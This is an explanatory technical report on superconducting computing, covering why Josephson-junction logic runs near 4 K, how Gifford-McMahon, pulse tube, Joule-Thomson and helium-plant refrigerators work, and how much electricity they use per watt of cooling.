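# Cryocoolers and Helium Supply for Superconducting Computers

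## Why superconducting logic has to run near 4 kelvin

Superconducting logic consists of digital circuits built from superconducting wires and Josephson junctions instead of transistors. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature, which is less than 20 degrees above absolute zero for the metals that circuit makers use. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 4 K is about −269 °C. The circuits are classical and compute with ordinary ones and zeros, although many of the terms used to describe them include the word "quantum".

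Laboratories have worked on superconducting circuits for decades, but for most of that time the cost of keeping them cold ruled out commercial use. Investors now argue that because AI data centers are running into limits on power supply, using some of that power for refrigeration can be worthwhile if the chips are good enough (Reuters, *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*, 2025).

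Any large superconducting computer will need refrigerators that reach about 4 K, and helium to fill them. A government might be able to limit such machines by restricting the refrigerators or the helium, unless builders could avoid the restrictions.

### From a wire without resistance to a bit

In an ordinary wire, electrons scatter off the metal's atoms and lose energy as heat. Below a superconductor's critical temperature, electrons bind into pairs, and all the pairs share one quantum wave. Breaking a pair takes a minimum energy, called the gap, which ordinary scattering cannot supply, so a steady current flows without loss.

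The shared wave has to join up with itself around a closed superconducting ring, so the magnetic flux through the ring comes only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, Φ₀ = h/2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. A ring that holds one flux quantum can represent a one, and an empty ring can represent a zero. The current that maintains the flux circulates indefinitely, as imec, a chip research center in Leuven, Belgium, explained in a June 2024 account of its superconducting program.

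A Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a barrier a few nanometers thick, lets flux in and out of the ring. Electron pairs cross the barrier with no voltage until the current exceeds a limit, the critical current I_c. Above that limit, the wave on one side slips by a full turn relative to the wave on the other, which produces a voltage proportional to the rate of slipping, V = (Φ₀/2π) dφ/dt. Adding up this voltage over one full turn gives exactly Φ₀, so every pulse, called a single flux quantum pulse, has the same area, about 2 millivolts times 1 picosecond, whatever the size of the junction. In the most common family of circuits, rapid single flux quantum logic (RSFQ), a pulse that arrives between two clock ticks counts as a one, and no pulse counts as a zero.

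Each switching event releases roughly I_c × Φ₀ of heat, because a current of about I_c flows while the pulse lasts. For a critical current of 50 microamperes, that comes to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2026) gives the same value for the niobium circuits of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the main American research foundry for this technology. The figure from imec is lower, 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which implies a critical current near 10 microamperes by the same formula.

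Transistor circuits use far more energy than superconducting ones. Johnson compares a 4-bit adder in 5-nanometer silicon, which uses 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per addition, with one in a superconducting family called the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, which uses 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The ratio is 100,000, or about 100 when the refrigerator's electricity is included. For moving a bit, the ratio is about a million, or a thousand with cooling. The adder comparison slightly favors superconductors, because the parametron saves energy by using junctions that change state gradually, without emitting a full pulse, which makes it slower. Yokohama National University demonstrated a multiplier of this type in 2025, and its quoted energy is for operation at 1 gigahertz, while pulse-based circuits can exceed 100 gigahertz.

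### Why 4 K, and why helium

Niobium, the standard material, has a critical temperature of about 9.2 K. A niobium wire still superconducts at 9 K, but a niobium logic circuit would be useless there, because the energy gap shrinks towards zero near the critical temperature and the junctions' critical current falls with it. According to the standard theory of tunnel junctions, the critical current is about nine tenths of its maximum at 4.2 K but less than a third at 8 K. It also becomes more sensitive to temperature. A drift of a tenth of a kelvin changes it by about 1% at 4.2 K and by about 7% at 8 K. A chip with many thousands of junctions cannot tolerate changes that large, because each junction has to switch at its intended current. Designers therefore run circuits at around half the critical temperature, which for niobium is 4 to 5 K.

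Heat also causes errors. Random thermal motion at 4.2 K has a typical energy of 6 × 10⁻²³ joules, about 1,700 times smaller than a switching energy of 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Only a fraction of the switching energy acts as a barrier against accidental switching, because logic gates hold their junctions close to the critical current so that a small incoming pulse can switch them. A machine with 5 × 10¹¹ junctions and a 30-gigahertz clock has up to 10²² chances for an accidental switch every second. For this reason, Johnson puts the lowest usable critical current in the tens of microamperes, which places imec's implied 10 microamperes at the very edge of the usable range.

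This type of refrigerator needs helium because it works by compressing a fluid at room temperature and letting it expand at the cold end, and every other substance is frozen solid at 4 K. Nitrogen freezes at 63 K, neon at about 25 K and hydrogen, the last to freeze, at 14 K. At atmospheric pressure, helium boils at 4.2 K and never freezes; solidifying it takes at least 25 atmospheres. The rare isotope helium-3 also stays fluid, but it is far scarcer than ordinary helium-4, so it cannot make up for a shortage. Magnetic refrigerators pump heat by magnetizing and demagnetizing a solid, but the common ones start from a stage that helium has already cooled to about 4 K.

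Several of the copper oxides discovered in the 1980s superconduct above 77 K, so liquid nitrogen would be cold enough for them. But nobody has learned to make millions of junctions from them with closely matched critical currents. Thermal noise is also 18 times as high at 77 K as at 4.2 K, so each junction would need a correspondingly larger current to stay reliable.

### Would warmer circuits help?

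A more realistic step up is to replace niobium with one of its nitrides. *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026), a presentation of imec's process, lists a critical temperature above 13 K for niobium titanium nitride (NbTiN), against about 9 K for niobium. imec has made wires with a critical temperature of 14 K. If 4.2 K suits niobium, the equivalent temperature for a 14 K material is about 6.4 K, the same fraction of its critical temperature. At 10 K, by the standard theory, it would keep about 60% of its critical current, which is perhaps workable but leaves less margin than niobium has today. The actual figure may be lower for imec's junctions, which have amorphous silicon barriers. According to Johnson, junctions with disordered barriers, such as doped amorphous silicon, lose critical current much faster as temperature rises than junctions with aluminum oxide barriers.

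Running at 10 K instead of 4.2 K would save less electricity than the temperatures suggest. Thermal noise at 10 K is 2.4 times that at 4.2 K, so a designer already at the noise limit would have to raise the critical current, and with it the energy of every switching event, by the same factor. The electricity an ideal refrigerator needs per watt of heat removed falls by almost exactly that factor, so the two effects cancel. Some saving would remain because the electricity needed by real refrigerators falls somewhat more than that, and the heat that leaks in along cables does not grow with the critical current.

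A circuit running at 10 K would still need helium, because hydrogen is solid at that temperature. To use hydrogen instead, a designer would have to run the circuit above 14 K, which is roughly where NbTiN stops superconducting.

Imec chose the nitride for density, not to run warmer. A flux-quantum circuit needs about one inductor for every junction, and the product of inductance and critical current has to stay near Φ₀, so inductors cannot simply shrink along with everything else. For an older niobium process, Johnson gives a typical inductor as 5 picohenries and the wire as 0.2 picohenries per micrometer, so one inductor takes 25 micrometers of wire. Current in a thin nitride film has much more inertia, and this "kinetic" inductance comes to about 4 picohenries per micrometer, so a little over one micrometer is enough. Rouse also cites density and adds that imec's junctions need no external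 resistor. In conventional junctions, that resistor multiplies the area about tenfold. The nitride also survives processing at 420 °C, while niobium circuits have to stay below about 200 °C, and the higher limit makes it possible to use standard chip-factory recipes.

Laboratories have made the individual parts. *Fabrication and Properties of NbN/NbNx/NbN and Nb/NbNx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2025) covers junctions made entirely of niobium nitride, and *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) cites earlier work on single-flux-quantum circuits built from nitride junctions. Rouse lists wires 50 nanometers wide in three metal layers, junctions 210 nanometers across, and capacitors, but no complete logic circuit at either 10 K or 4 K. Rouse credits NbTiN with easing the demand for cooling in single-photon detectors rather than in logic circuits. For computing, imec's plan through 2030 keeps the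 processor stacks at 4 K and moves only the conventional memory and silicon support chips to 77 K.

### The machines on paper

The best-known proposal is imec's "data center in a shoebox". In imec's 2024 description, about 100 circuit boards stacked in the volume of a shoebox would perform 20 exaFLOPS, or 20 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The stack would give off 1 kilowatt at the cold end and draw the equivalent of 500 kilowatts at room temperature. The boards can be stacked because each chip gives off little heat; silicon processors stacked the same way would overheat. Early calculations predicted a hundred times the energy efficiency of the best silicon and a thousand times the density.

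All of these figures are design estimates, and the efficiency depends on how operations are counted. Twenty exaFLOPS for 500 kilowatts is 40 trillion operations per second per watt. The advertised figure of more than 100 trillion relies on a more generous count of 80 exaFLOPS, which uses 8-bit numbers and includes operations skipped because they involve zeros. Johnson puts Nvidia's GB200, a 2024 product with two AI processors, at 20 petaFLOPS for 2,700 watts, or about 7 trillion per watt. If the number formats match, imec's design would be about 20 times as efficient on the 80-exaFLOPS count, a large gain but well short of a hundredfold. Silicon chips have also improved since 2024.

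Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, two of the scientists behind imec's program, have since left to found Snowcap Compute, a company based in Palo Alto, California. It launched in June 2025 with $23 million and Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger on its board. It also plans to use NbTiN. Reuters reported that Snowcap claims about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including cooling, and plans to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later. Flaherty's *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing* gives the operating temperature as 4.5 K and describes the 2026 chips as test chips that Snowcap will produce with customers. Deep Tech Week's event listing, *Snowcap Compute*, repeats the factor of 100,000 in energy per switch and mentions cooling with the helium equipment that quantum computers already use. The difference between 100,000 and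 25 is a fair measure of how much of the advantage is lost to the refrigerator and the rest of the system.

Snowcap does not appear to have announced a finished chip as of early December 2026. The latest news about imec's own process concerns analog neural networks rather than digital logic. *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, published by Photonics Online on December 1, 2026, announced that imec had invested in Great Sky, whose chips implement these networks and communicate by single photons. The partners plan proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with ordinary silicon and would also run cold.

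### How far the circuits have come

The distance between these plans and working hardware is easiest to see in junction counts. Holmes (2026), in *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics*, a talk from October 2025 by the head of the international roadmap team for cryogenic electronics, collects them:

| Circuit | Josephson junctions |
|---|---|
| Largest logic circuit demonstrated | 8.1 × 10⁵ |
| Bitcoin-mining chip (minimum) | 3 × 10⁶ |
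| One compute-core chip in the imec design | 5 × 10⁷ |
| One dense memory chip in the imec design | 5 × 10⁸ |
| The imec design, about 1,200 chips | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The largest working chip has just under one million junctions, and the whole system needs 5 × 10¹¹, about 600,000 times more. Compared with that same chip, the compute core needs about 60 times more junctions and the memory chip about 600 times more. Memory accounts for most of the system's junctions, and the 64 compute cores hold less than 1%.

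The total of 5 × 10¹¹ is probably too low for the full shoebox. If every junction in those 64 cores switched on every tick of a 30-gigahertz clock, they would produce about 10²⁰ switching events a second. At 20 exaFLOPS, that is only five events per arithmetic operation, while Yokohama's small multiplier alone contains 1,624 junctions. Holmes's count makes sense for a single board, but a stack of 100 such boards would need something closer to 5 × 10¹³.

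The record circuit is also simpler than its size suggests. It seems to be the shift register of about a million junctions that Johnson shows. The register is a chain of identical cells that pass bits along, and it is useful mainly for testing a fabrication process. Ordinary RSFQ logic has reached only about 25,000 junctions by Holmes's count. Holmes lists no demonstrated circuit for pulse-conserving logic, the family that the imec design relies on, and estimates that the design depends on five or more new technologies, including memory and power delivery.

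Density is the obstacle researchers mention most. *Planar Josephson junctions for sensors and electronics* (2025) describes RSFQ as having reached a "scalability" limit because its small superconducting loops are hard to shrink. Lincoln Laboratory's older process fits about a million junctions on a square centimeter, and the target for its next one is 100 million. Rouse gives imec's target as 4 million per square millimeter, which is four times Lincoln's target. At that density, a 144-square-millimeter chip would hold roughly the 5 × 10⁸ junctions that Holmes assigns to a memory chip. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* proposes removing the inductors altogether to increase density a hundredfold.

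Denser chips would still have problems with trapped magnetic flux and architecture. As a chip cools through its critical temperature, stray flux can become trapped in the superconducting film and disrupt the logic. Lincoln Laboratory is still studying where the flux gets trapped and how to keep it away from the circuits. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes an attempt to build a conventional processor core in superconducting logic. Nearly every gate needs its own clock pulse, so a direct translation of the design required a hundred or more pipeline stages, compared with fewer than thirty in aggressive silicon designs. The team concluded that an instruction processor was probably the wrong thing to build. The review also lists the need for 4 K among the practical obstacles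 to large-scale use.

Holmes plots what would happen if the number of junctions per circuit doubled every year from about a million in 2025, a pace he calls challenging. At that rate, a chip as complex as imec's compute core would become possible around 2031, and the dense memory chip around 2034.

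## How 4-kelvin refrigerators work and how much electricity they use

A refrigerator must do work to move the heat from superconducting chips at 4 K to room temperature, because heat does not flow from cold to warm on its own. Engineers rate refrigerators by specific power, the watts of electricity a machine draws per watt of heat it removes at the cold end (W/W). Equipment on sale today ranges from about 250 W/W for large helium plants to more than 5,000 W/W for some cryocoolers, so the choice of refrigerator can change the electricity needed to cool a computer twentyfold.

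### The Carnot minimum

Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on specific power. Suppose a refrigerator removes heat Q_c from a chip at temperature T_c, uses work W to do so, and releases the total, Q_c + W, into a room at temperature T_h. The chip's entropy falls by Q_c/T_c, and the room's entropy rises by (Q_c + W)/T_h. Total entropy cannot fall, so

(Q_c + W)/T_h ≥ Q_c/T_c, and therefore W/Q_c ≥ (T_h − T_c)/T_c.

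For a room at 300 K and a chip at 4.2 K, the Carnot limit on the power needed to remove each watt of heat is (300 − 4.2)/4.2 ≈ 70 watts, whatever the design of the refrigerator.

The limit drops quickly as the cold end gets warmer, to 66 W/W at 4.5 K, 29 at 10 K and less than 6 at 45 K. Some of the heat in a cold machine leaks in from outside, along cables and as radiation from warm walls. An ideal refrigerator needs a twelfth as much work to remove a watt of this heat at 45 K as at 4.2 K. Most 4 K cryocoolers therefore have two stages. The warmer one, at about 45 K, cools a metal shield around the cold parts, and the colder one cools the chips.

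Real refrigerators fall well short of the Carnot limit. *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (Radebaugh, 2020), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts 4 K coolers with less than 2 watts of cooling power at under 1% of Carnot efficiency and very large plants at about 35%. At 4.2 K, those percentages correspond to more than 7,000 watts and about 200 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. The best current cryocoolers of the ordinary types reach between 1% and 2% of Carnot efficiency.

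### The Gifford-McMahon cycle

A Gifford-McMahon (GM) cooler has a compressor at room temperature and a cold head, joined by two gas lines, one at high pressure and one at low. Inside the cold head, a loose-fitting piston, the displacer, moves back and forth in a cylinder. It barely compresses the gas. Its job is to shift helium from one end of the cylinder to the other, and the gas has to pass through the regenerator on the way. One cycle runs as follows:

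1. The displacer sits at the cold end. A valve opens to the high-pressure line, and helium fills the warm end of the cylinder.
2. The displacer moves to the warm end and drives the gas through the regenerator into the space that opens up at the cold end. The gas leaves its heat in the regenerator and arrives almost as cold as the load.
3. The high-pressure valve closes and the low-pressure valve opens. The gas in the cold space expands, gets colder still, and absorbs heat from the load.
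4. The displacer returns to the cold end and pushes the gas back out through the regenerator, where it picks up the heat it left there. It flows back to the compressor at close to room temperature.

The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Innovative Cryogenic Cooling Material Using Spin Frustration from Abundant Elements*, Terada, Mamiya and colleagues ran a small two-stage GM cooler at 1.2 cycles a second, between pressures of 0.8 and 2.1 megapascals (roughly 8 and 21 atmospheres). Its warm stage spanned 300 to 35 K and its cold stage 35 to 4 K.

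Those numbers are enough to estimate what an ideal version could do. If helium were an ideal gas and the regenerator perfect, the heat absorbed per cycle would equal the work the gas does in the cold space, V(p_high − p_low), where V is the volume of that space. That is 1.3 joules per cubic centimeter per cycle, or about 1.6 watts at 1.2 cycles a second. Filling the space takes about p_high·V/(R·T_c) moles of gas, where R is the gas constant, and an ideal compressor spends R·T_h·ln(p_high/p_low) on each mole. The efficiency relative to Carnot is then close to

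(1 − p_low/p_high) / ln(p_high/p_low) ≈ 64%.

The missing third is the price of the valves, because gas rushes through them from high pressure to low without doing any useful work.

Manufacturers accept that loss because valves make the compressor cheap. Cold Facts' *Stirling and Gifford McMahon Cryocoolers* (2018) explains that valves let the displacer run at a different speed from the compressor, so a builder can use a standard commercial compressor instead of a custom one. These compressors come from the air-conditioning industry and are lubricated with oil. The system has to remove all the oil from the helium, since oil would freeze in the cold head and block it.

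### The pulse tube cycle

A pulse tube cooler for 4 K uses the same kind of compressor, with a rotating valve and a regenerator, but has no displacer. In its place is a plain tube of helium. The warm end of the tube connects through a narrow orifice to a reservoir, a tank large enough that its pressure hardly changes. Radebaugh describes the cycle for a piston-driven version. With a valve instead of a piston, it goes like this:

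1. The valve opens to the high-pressure line. Helium flows through the regenerator into the cold end of the tube and compresses the gas already inside, which warms up.
2. The pressure in the tube is now higher than in the reservoir, so gas at the warm end flows through the orifice into the reservoir. On the way, it gives up heat to the room through a heat exchanger.
3. The valve switches to the low-pressure line, and the gas in the tube expands and cools.
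4. The reservoir is now at the higher pressure. Gas flows back out of it through the orifice and pushes the cold gas past the cold end, where it absorbs heat from the load before leaving through the regenerator.

The helium in the middle of a pulse tube never leaves the tube. It acts as a displacer and insulates the cold end from the warm end as long as it does not mix. The first pulse tubes, in the 1960s, reached only 124 K. Adding the orifice in 1984 lowered this to 105 K, and moving the orifice to its present position a year later lowered it to 60 K. Two-stage versions now reach about 2 K.

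A pulse tube has no displacer to return the work of expansion to the warm end, so the orifice turns that work into heat. This limits the efficiency to T_c/T_h, instead of the Carnot efficiency of T_c/(T_h − T_c). The limit is 27% below Carnot at 80 K but only 1.4% below it at 4.2 K, so the lost work cannot explain why 4 K pulse tubes use so much electricity.

The main attraction of pulse tubes is low vibration. Radebaugh cites a comparison in which a commercial GM cooler shook its mounting flange with a peak force of 178 newtons, against 3.6 newtons for a pulse tube. Later measurements, however, found that the cold tips of both types moved about 10 micrometers. A pulse tube has to stand roughly upright with its cold end down, or convection stirs the gas in the tube. *Development of High Cooling Capacity and High Efficiency 4.2 K Pulse Tube* (Hao, Cosco and colleagues, 2022) reports that tilting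 one by 40 degrees reduced its cooling capacity by less than 0.1 watts at 4.2 K but by 15 to 18 watts at 45 K.

### Why regenerators need rare earths

The valves cause only a small part of the loss. Even if the compressor wasted half of its electricity, the ideal GM cooler above would still reach 32% of Carnot, or about 220 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. The best current GM cooler needs 3,750. Some of the extra electricity provides useful cooling at the warm stage, but much of the rest is lost in the cold stage's regenerator.

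A regenerator is a container packed with fine mesh or small spheres. Cold Facts (2014) lists its requirements as a large surface area, little resistance to flow, little conduction of heat from the warm end to the cold end, and a higher heat capacity than the gas. These requirements conflict. For example, smaller spheres have more surface area but obstruct the flow more.

A 4 K refrigerator can tolerate very little heat getting past its regenerator. At Terada's pressures, a gram of ideal helium would provide about 5.4 joules of cooling at 4.2 K, but it must first leave about 160 joules in the regenerator as it cools from 35 K. If a little over 3% of that heat reaches the cold end, it cancels all of the cooling.

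Ordinary materials cannot hold that much heat at these temperatures. A solid stores heat mostly in the vibrations of its atoms, which can take up energy only in fixed steps. In the cold, most of these steps are too large for the thermal energy available. Heat capacity therefore falls with roughly the cube of the temperature, so halving the temperature cuts it to about an eighth. At 4.2 K, a cubic centimeter of lead, the best of the ordinary metals, absorbs less than 0.01 joules per kelvin, while the same volume of compressed helium absorbs several tenths of a joule. The lead then takes on the temperature of the gas instead of warming or cooling it, and the regenerator stops working.

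Rare-earth compounds store heat in the orientation of their atomic magnets, which point in random directions when the material is warm and line up when it cools past a certain temperature. The magnets release heat as they line up and absorb it when the material warms again, so the material has a large heat capacity around that temperature. According to Terada and colleagues, the total entropy available is proportional to ln(2J + 1), where J measures the size of the atom's angular momentum. For holmium, J is 8, so each atom has 17 possible orientations and the total entropy is about 24 joules per mole per kelvin.

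Iron atoms are also magnetic and large enough for the purpose, but their magnetism lines up at too high a temperature. It comes from exposed outer electrons that interact strongly with neighboring atoms, so in many iron compounds it is already lined up at room temperature and can't absorb or release heat at 4 K. In rare earths, the magnetic electrons lie deep inside the atom and interact only weakly with neighboring atoms, so the magnetism in compounds such as erbium-nickel (Er₃Ni) and holmium-copper (HoCu₂) lines up only below about 10 K.

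Before 1990, a GM cooler needed an extra Joule-Thomson stage to reach 4 K. Radebaugh dates the breakthrough to that year, when researchers in Japan replaced the lead spheres in the cold stage of a GM cooler with Er₃Ni and reached 4.5 K. A technique for making smooth spheres from brittle rare-earth compounds, published the same year, helped turn the result into a product.

No single compound covers the whole range, because each one absorbs heat best near its own ordering temperature. Designers therefore layer different materials, using stainless steel mesh down to about 50 K, lead from there to about 20 K, and holmium-copper or erbium-nickel below that. Gadolinium oxysulfide (Gd₂O₂S), which has a large heat capacity around 4 K, can go at the coldest end. In *Multilayer Ceramic Regenerator Materials for 4 K Cooling*, Numazawa, Kamiya and colleagues (2006) replaced some of the gadolinium with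 terbium to fill the gap between 6 and 8 K. Lei, Dunn and colleagues report in *SHI's Two-Stage 4 K GM Cryocoolers* that Sumitomo Heavy Industries, a leading Japanese manufacturer, increased cooling capacity by over 20% at the same input power by changing the mix of materials along the regenerator.

Near 4 K, helium is close to becoming a liquid and no longer behaves like an ideal gas. Radebaugh, Huang and colleagues found that this increases regenerator losses, which no solid regenerator material can fully correct. Helium-3 boils at a lower temperature than helium-4 and stays closer to an ideal gas. In *Calculated Performance of Low Porosity Regenerators at 4 K* (2009), a simulated helium-3 regenerator with tightly packed material was about 3.8 times as efficient as a helium-4 one with ordinary spheres, at 30 cycles a second. That figure reflects changes to both the isotope and the packing,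 and helium-3 is too scarce for large machines.

Builders can recover some of the cooling lost in the regenerator. Hao, Zerkle and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a 5 W/4.2 K two-stage pulse tube cryocooler*, attached a heat exchanger partway along the cold regenerator and obtained 3.78 watts of cooling at 10 K without reducing the cooling at 4.2 K. A computer could use this extra cooling to intercept heat coming down its cables.

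Terada and colleagues tried to replace the rare earths entirely with an oxide of copper and iron in which the iron atoms sit in triangles. Each iron atom's magnetic moment tends to point opposite to its neighbors', but three in a triangle cannot all do so at once. This "frustration" prevents magnetic ordering until the material cools to about 14 K. Replacing 2% of the iron with aluminum spread the heat capacity over a wider temperature range and nearly doubled it at 4.2 K. The team filled the colder half of the regenerator in an RDK-101D, one of Sumitomo's smallest 4 K coolers, with this material and the other half with lead.

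With the new material, the cooler performed as well at around 10 K as it does with holmium-copper. At 4.2 K it removed 0.117 watts of heat, which Terada and colleagues compare with a commercial specification of 0.1 watts. But Lei and colleagues give the RDK-101D's capacity as 0.2 watts on a 60-hertz supply, which the test used. By that standard, the new material provides about 60% of the normal cooling. The material's heat capacity drops sharply below 5 K, and the proposed remedy is to add another frustrated magnet that works better at those temperatures.

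Each cooler needs little rare earth. Terada and colleagues estimate that equipping 100,000 MRI scanners with GM coolers would take about 100 tons of holmium, or a kilogram per scanner. They put world holmium output at 10 tons a year, while NIMS's *No Need for Rare Earths or Liquid Helium!* (2025), the press release for the same experiment, puts it at 100 tons. Equipping the scanners would therefore take about ten years of world output by the first figure, or one year by the second.

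### Adding a Joule-Thomson stage

A cooler can also avoid the regenerator problem by using Joule-Thomson (JT) expansion instead of a regenerator at its coldest point. JT expansion forces gas through a narrow opening, with no piston or turbine to extract work. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but below roughly 45 K, helium atoms attract one another enough that pulling them apart uses up thermal energy, so the gas cools and some of it can turn to liquid. A GM cooler can get the helium cold enough for this to work. Radebaugh gives a precooling range of 10 to 18 K for small helium JT coolers, where regenerators still perform well.

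Ikeda and Sasazaki's *Cryocooler Application for Accelerator and Development Status of Powerful Cryocooler at SHI* describes Sumitomo's version, the RJT-100, which has two separate helium circuits. One drives an ordinary two-stage GM cooler. In the other, two compressors in series raise the pressure of the helium, which then flows down through four heat exchangers and past the stages of the GM cooler. At the bottom, the helium expands through a fixed orifice and part of it liquefies. The liquid boils as it absorbs heat from the load, and the cold vapor returns through the heat exchangers, cooling the incoming helium. Boiling a gram of helium absorbs about 21 joules, so removing 9 watts means boiling a little over 0.4 grams a second.

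The boiling liquid also keeps the temperature steady, because the pressure above it fixes its boiling point. In tests of a prototype, the temperature varied by 4 millikelvin, compared with about 660 millikelvin at the cold stage of the GM cooler beside it. Superconducting logic would benefit from this stability because the critical current of its junctions depends on temperature.

One drawback is that the prototype took 13 hours to cool down with no load attached, while an ordinary GM cooler takes less than one. The commercial system also has a firm limit of 9 watts, whereas an overloaded GM cooler keeps running at a higher temperature. The prototype was less efficient at part load, drawing 53% of its full power when turned down to 37% of its cooling capacity. Holmes and Van Sciver add in *Refrigeration Systems for Quantum, Cryogenic Computing* that frozen impurities can clog the JT opening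 over time if the design does not guard against them.

Holmes and Van Sciver wanted a machine that provided around 10 watts of cooling and needed less than 1,000 W/W. At the time, buyers could choose between coolers of up to 2 watts, at about 5,000 W/W, and much larger plants, at 250 W/W at best. The RJT-100 meets the cooling target but needs about 1,570 W/W. Sumitomo now sells the system, and *Expansion of the line-up of high capacity 4 K GM-JT cryocooler system* (Iino and Ikeda, 2025) lists low-vibration models and faster cooldown among the company's next goals.

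### Helium plants

A helium plant has no regenerators. Gas flows steadily in one direction around a loop, through what engineers call the Claude cycle:

1. Compressors at room temperature raise the pressure of the helium. Water carries away the heat of compression, and filters remove the oil.
2. The high-pressure gas enters a chain of heat exchangers, where cold low-pressure gas flowing the other way cools it.
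3. At several points along the chain, part of the gas branches off through a turbine. It spins the turbine as it expands, loses energy and cools, then joins the low-pressure stream and helps to cool the gas that is still on its way down.
4. The remaining high-pressure gas expands through a JT valve, and part of it liquefies.
5. The liquid boils at the load. The vapor travels back up through the heat exchangers and returns to the compressors.

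Turbines make the cycle efficient because they extract work from the gas, and extracting work cools even an ideal gas. Helium that expands through a perfect turbine to a fifth of its pressure cools from 50 K to about 26 K. Several turbines in a row can also remove heat at intermediate temperatures, where the Carnot limit requires less work per joule of heat removed than at 4 K.

Returning the cold vapor to the refrigerator is just as important. By Radebaugh's figures, a gram of helium absorbs 21 joules when it boils and another 1,543 as it warms to room temperature. A laboratory that boils off liquid helium and collects the gas warm therefore wastes nearly all of the helium's cooling capacity. A plant connected directly to its load instead uses the cold vapor to chill incoming gas.

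The largest such system cools the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Radebaugh reports that its eight refrigerators can together remove 144 kilowatts at 4.5 K and 19.2 kilowatts at 1.8 K, using about 40 megawatts of electricity. With cooling water at 295 K, the Carnot minimum for that combined load is 12.4 megawatts, so the system reaches 31% of Carnot efficiency. Each refrigerator has 8 to 10 turbine stages.

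Smaller machines are much less efficient than large plants. Radebaugh puts small laboratory liquefiers with piston expanders at 5% to 8% of Carnot efficiency. He puts somewhat larger ones with turbines at about 12%, which would be around 550 watts of electricity per watt of cooling (W/W) at 4.5 K. Hasan, Ganni and colleagues (2025), in *Cryogenics for SRF accelerator facilities*, give 250 W/W at 4.5 K for large, efficient plants. The same plants need about 800 W/W at 2 K, so running chips colder than necessary would use much more electricity.

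### Current models and two ways to count

The RDK-101D draws about 1 kilowatt and removes 0.2 watts at 4.2 K on a 60-hertz supply, or 0.16 watts on a 50-hertz supply. Sumitomo's largest ordinary GM model, the RDE-418D4, draws 7.5 kilowatts and removes 2 watts. Lei and Xu report in *Development of a 2W 4 K Pulse Tube Refrigerator with Remote Valve* that the company's 2-watt pulse tube, the RP-222B3S, draws 11.5 to 14.5 kilowatts.

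The PT425, from the American manufacturer Cryomech, now part of Bluefors, removes 2.7 watts of heat using 13 kilowatts of electricity. It appeared in 2021 and uses the same compressor as the 2-watt model before it. Bluefors' *PT450 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* specifies 5 watts of cooling for 27 kilowatts of electricity, so the PT450 removes more heat than the PT425 but less per kilowatt.

Hansen and Tatkowski's article *There and Back Again* argues for cooling large numbers of quantum computers from central helium plants, and uses the PT425 refrigerator as its example. The PT425 draws 13,000 watts of electricity to remove 2.7 watts of heat at about 4 K, or about 4,800 watts per watt of cooling. The article gives a figure of about 1,700 because it also counts the 55 watts that the PT425 removes at 45 K at the same time.

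Adding watts at different temperatures directly would make no sense, since a watt at 45 K is much easier to remove. They convert each one into the amount of cooling at 4.5 K that would take the same work in an ideal refrigerator. For a room at 300 K, the calculation is:

- 55 watts at 45 K: the Carnot minimum is 5.67 W/W, against 65.7 at 4.5 K, so this counts as 55 × 5.67/65.7 ≈ 4.7 watts.
- 2.7 watts at 4.2 K: the Carnot minimum is 70.4 W/W, so this counts as 2.7 × 70.4/65.7 ≈ 2.9 watts.
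- The total is about 7.6 watts, and 13,000/7.6 ≈ 1,700 W/W.

On this count, more than 60% of the PT425's useful output comes from the 45 K stage. The same conversion works for the other models:

| Model | Type | Cooling at 4.2 K | Cooling at the warm stage | Electricity | W/W, 4.2 K only | W/W, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDK-101D | GM | 0.2 W | – | about 1 kW | 5,000 | – |
| RDE-418D4 | GM | 2.0 W | 50 W at 50 K | 7.5 kW | 3,750 | 1,260 |
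| RP-222B3S | Pulse tube | 2.0 W | 60 W at 50 K | 11.5–14.5 kW | 5,750–7,250 | 1,710–2,160 |
| PT425 | Pulse tube | 2.7 W | 55 W at 45 K | 13 kW | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| PT450 | Pulse tube | 5.0 W | 65 W at 45 K | 27 kW | 5,400 | 2,460 |
| RJT-100 | GM-JT | 9.0 W | needs a separate cooler | 14.1 kW | 1,570 | – |

Hansen and Tatkowski give a range of 250 to 450 W/W at 4.5 K for industrial plants, depending on size, and conclude that the PT425 uses more than four times as much electricity for the same cooling. The ratio ranges from 3.8 for the least efficient plants in their range to 6.8 for the most efficient. Two PT425s on each of 100 dilution refrigerators, the machines that cool qubits to millikelvin temperatures, would draw a total of 2.6 megawatts. Hansen and Tatkowski estimate that one plant could provide the same cooling with about 2 megawatts less. The combined load is about 1.5 kilowatts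 at 4.5 K, so this saving implies that the plant uses roughly 390 W/W, well within their range. Their estimate leaves little allowance for heat that leaks into the pipes between the plant and the refrigerators, but a load 20% larger would reduce the saving by only about 0.1 megawatts.

The figure of 1,700 W/W is fair when the machine uses all 55 watts of cooling at 45 K. A dilution refrigerator may come close, since it has large shields and a lot of wiring to cool. It is also the right figure to compare with a plant's rating at 4.5 K if the plant has to supply the same cooling at both temperatures.

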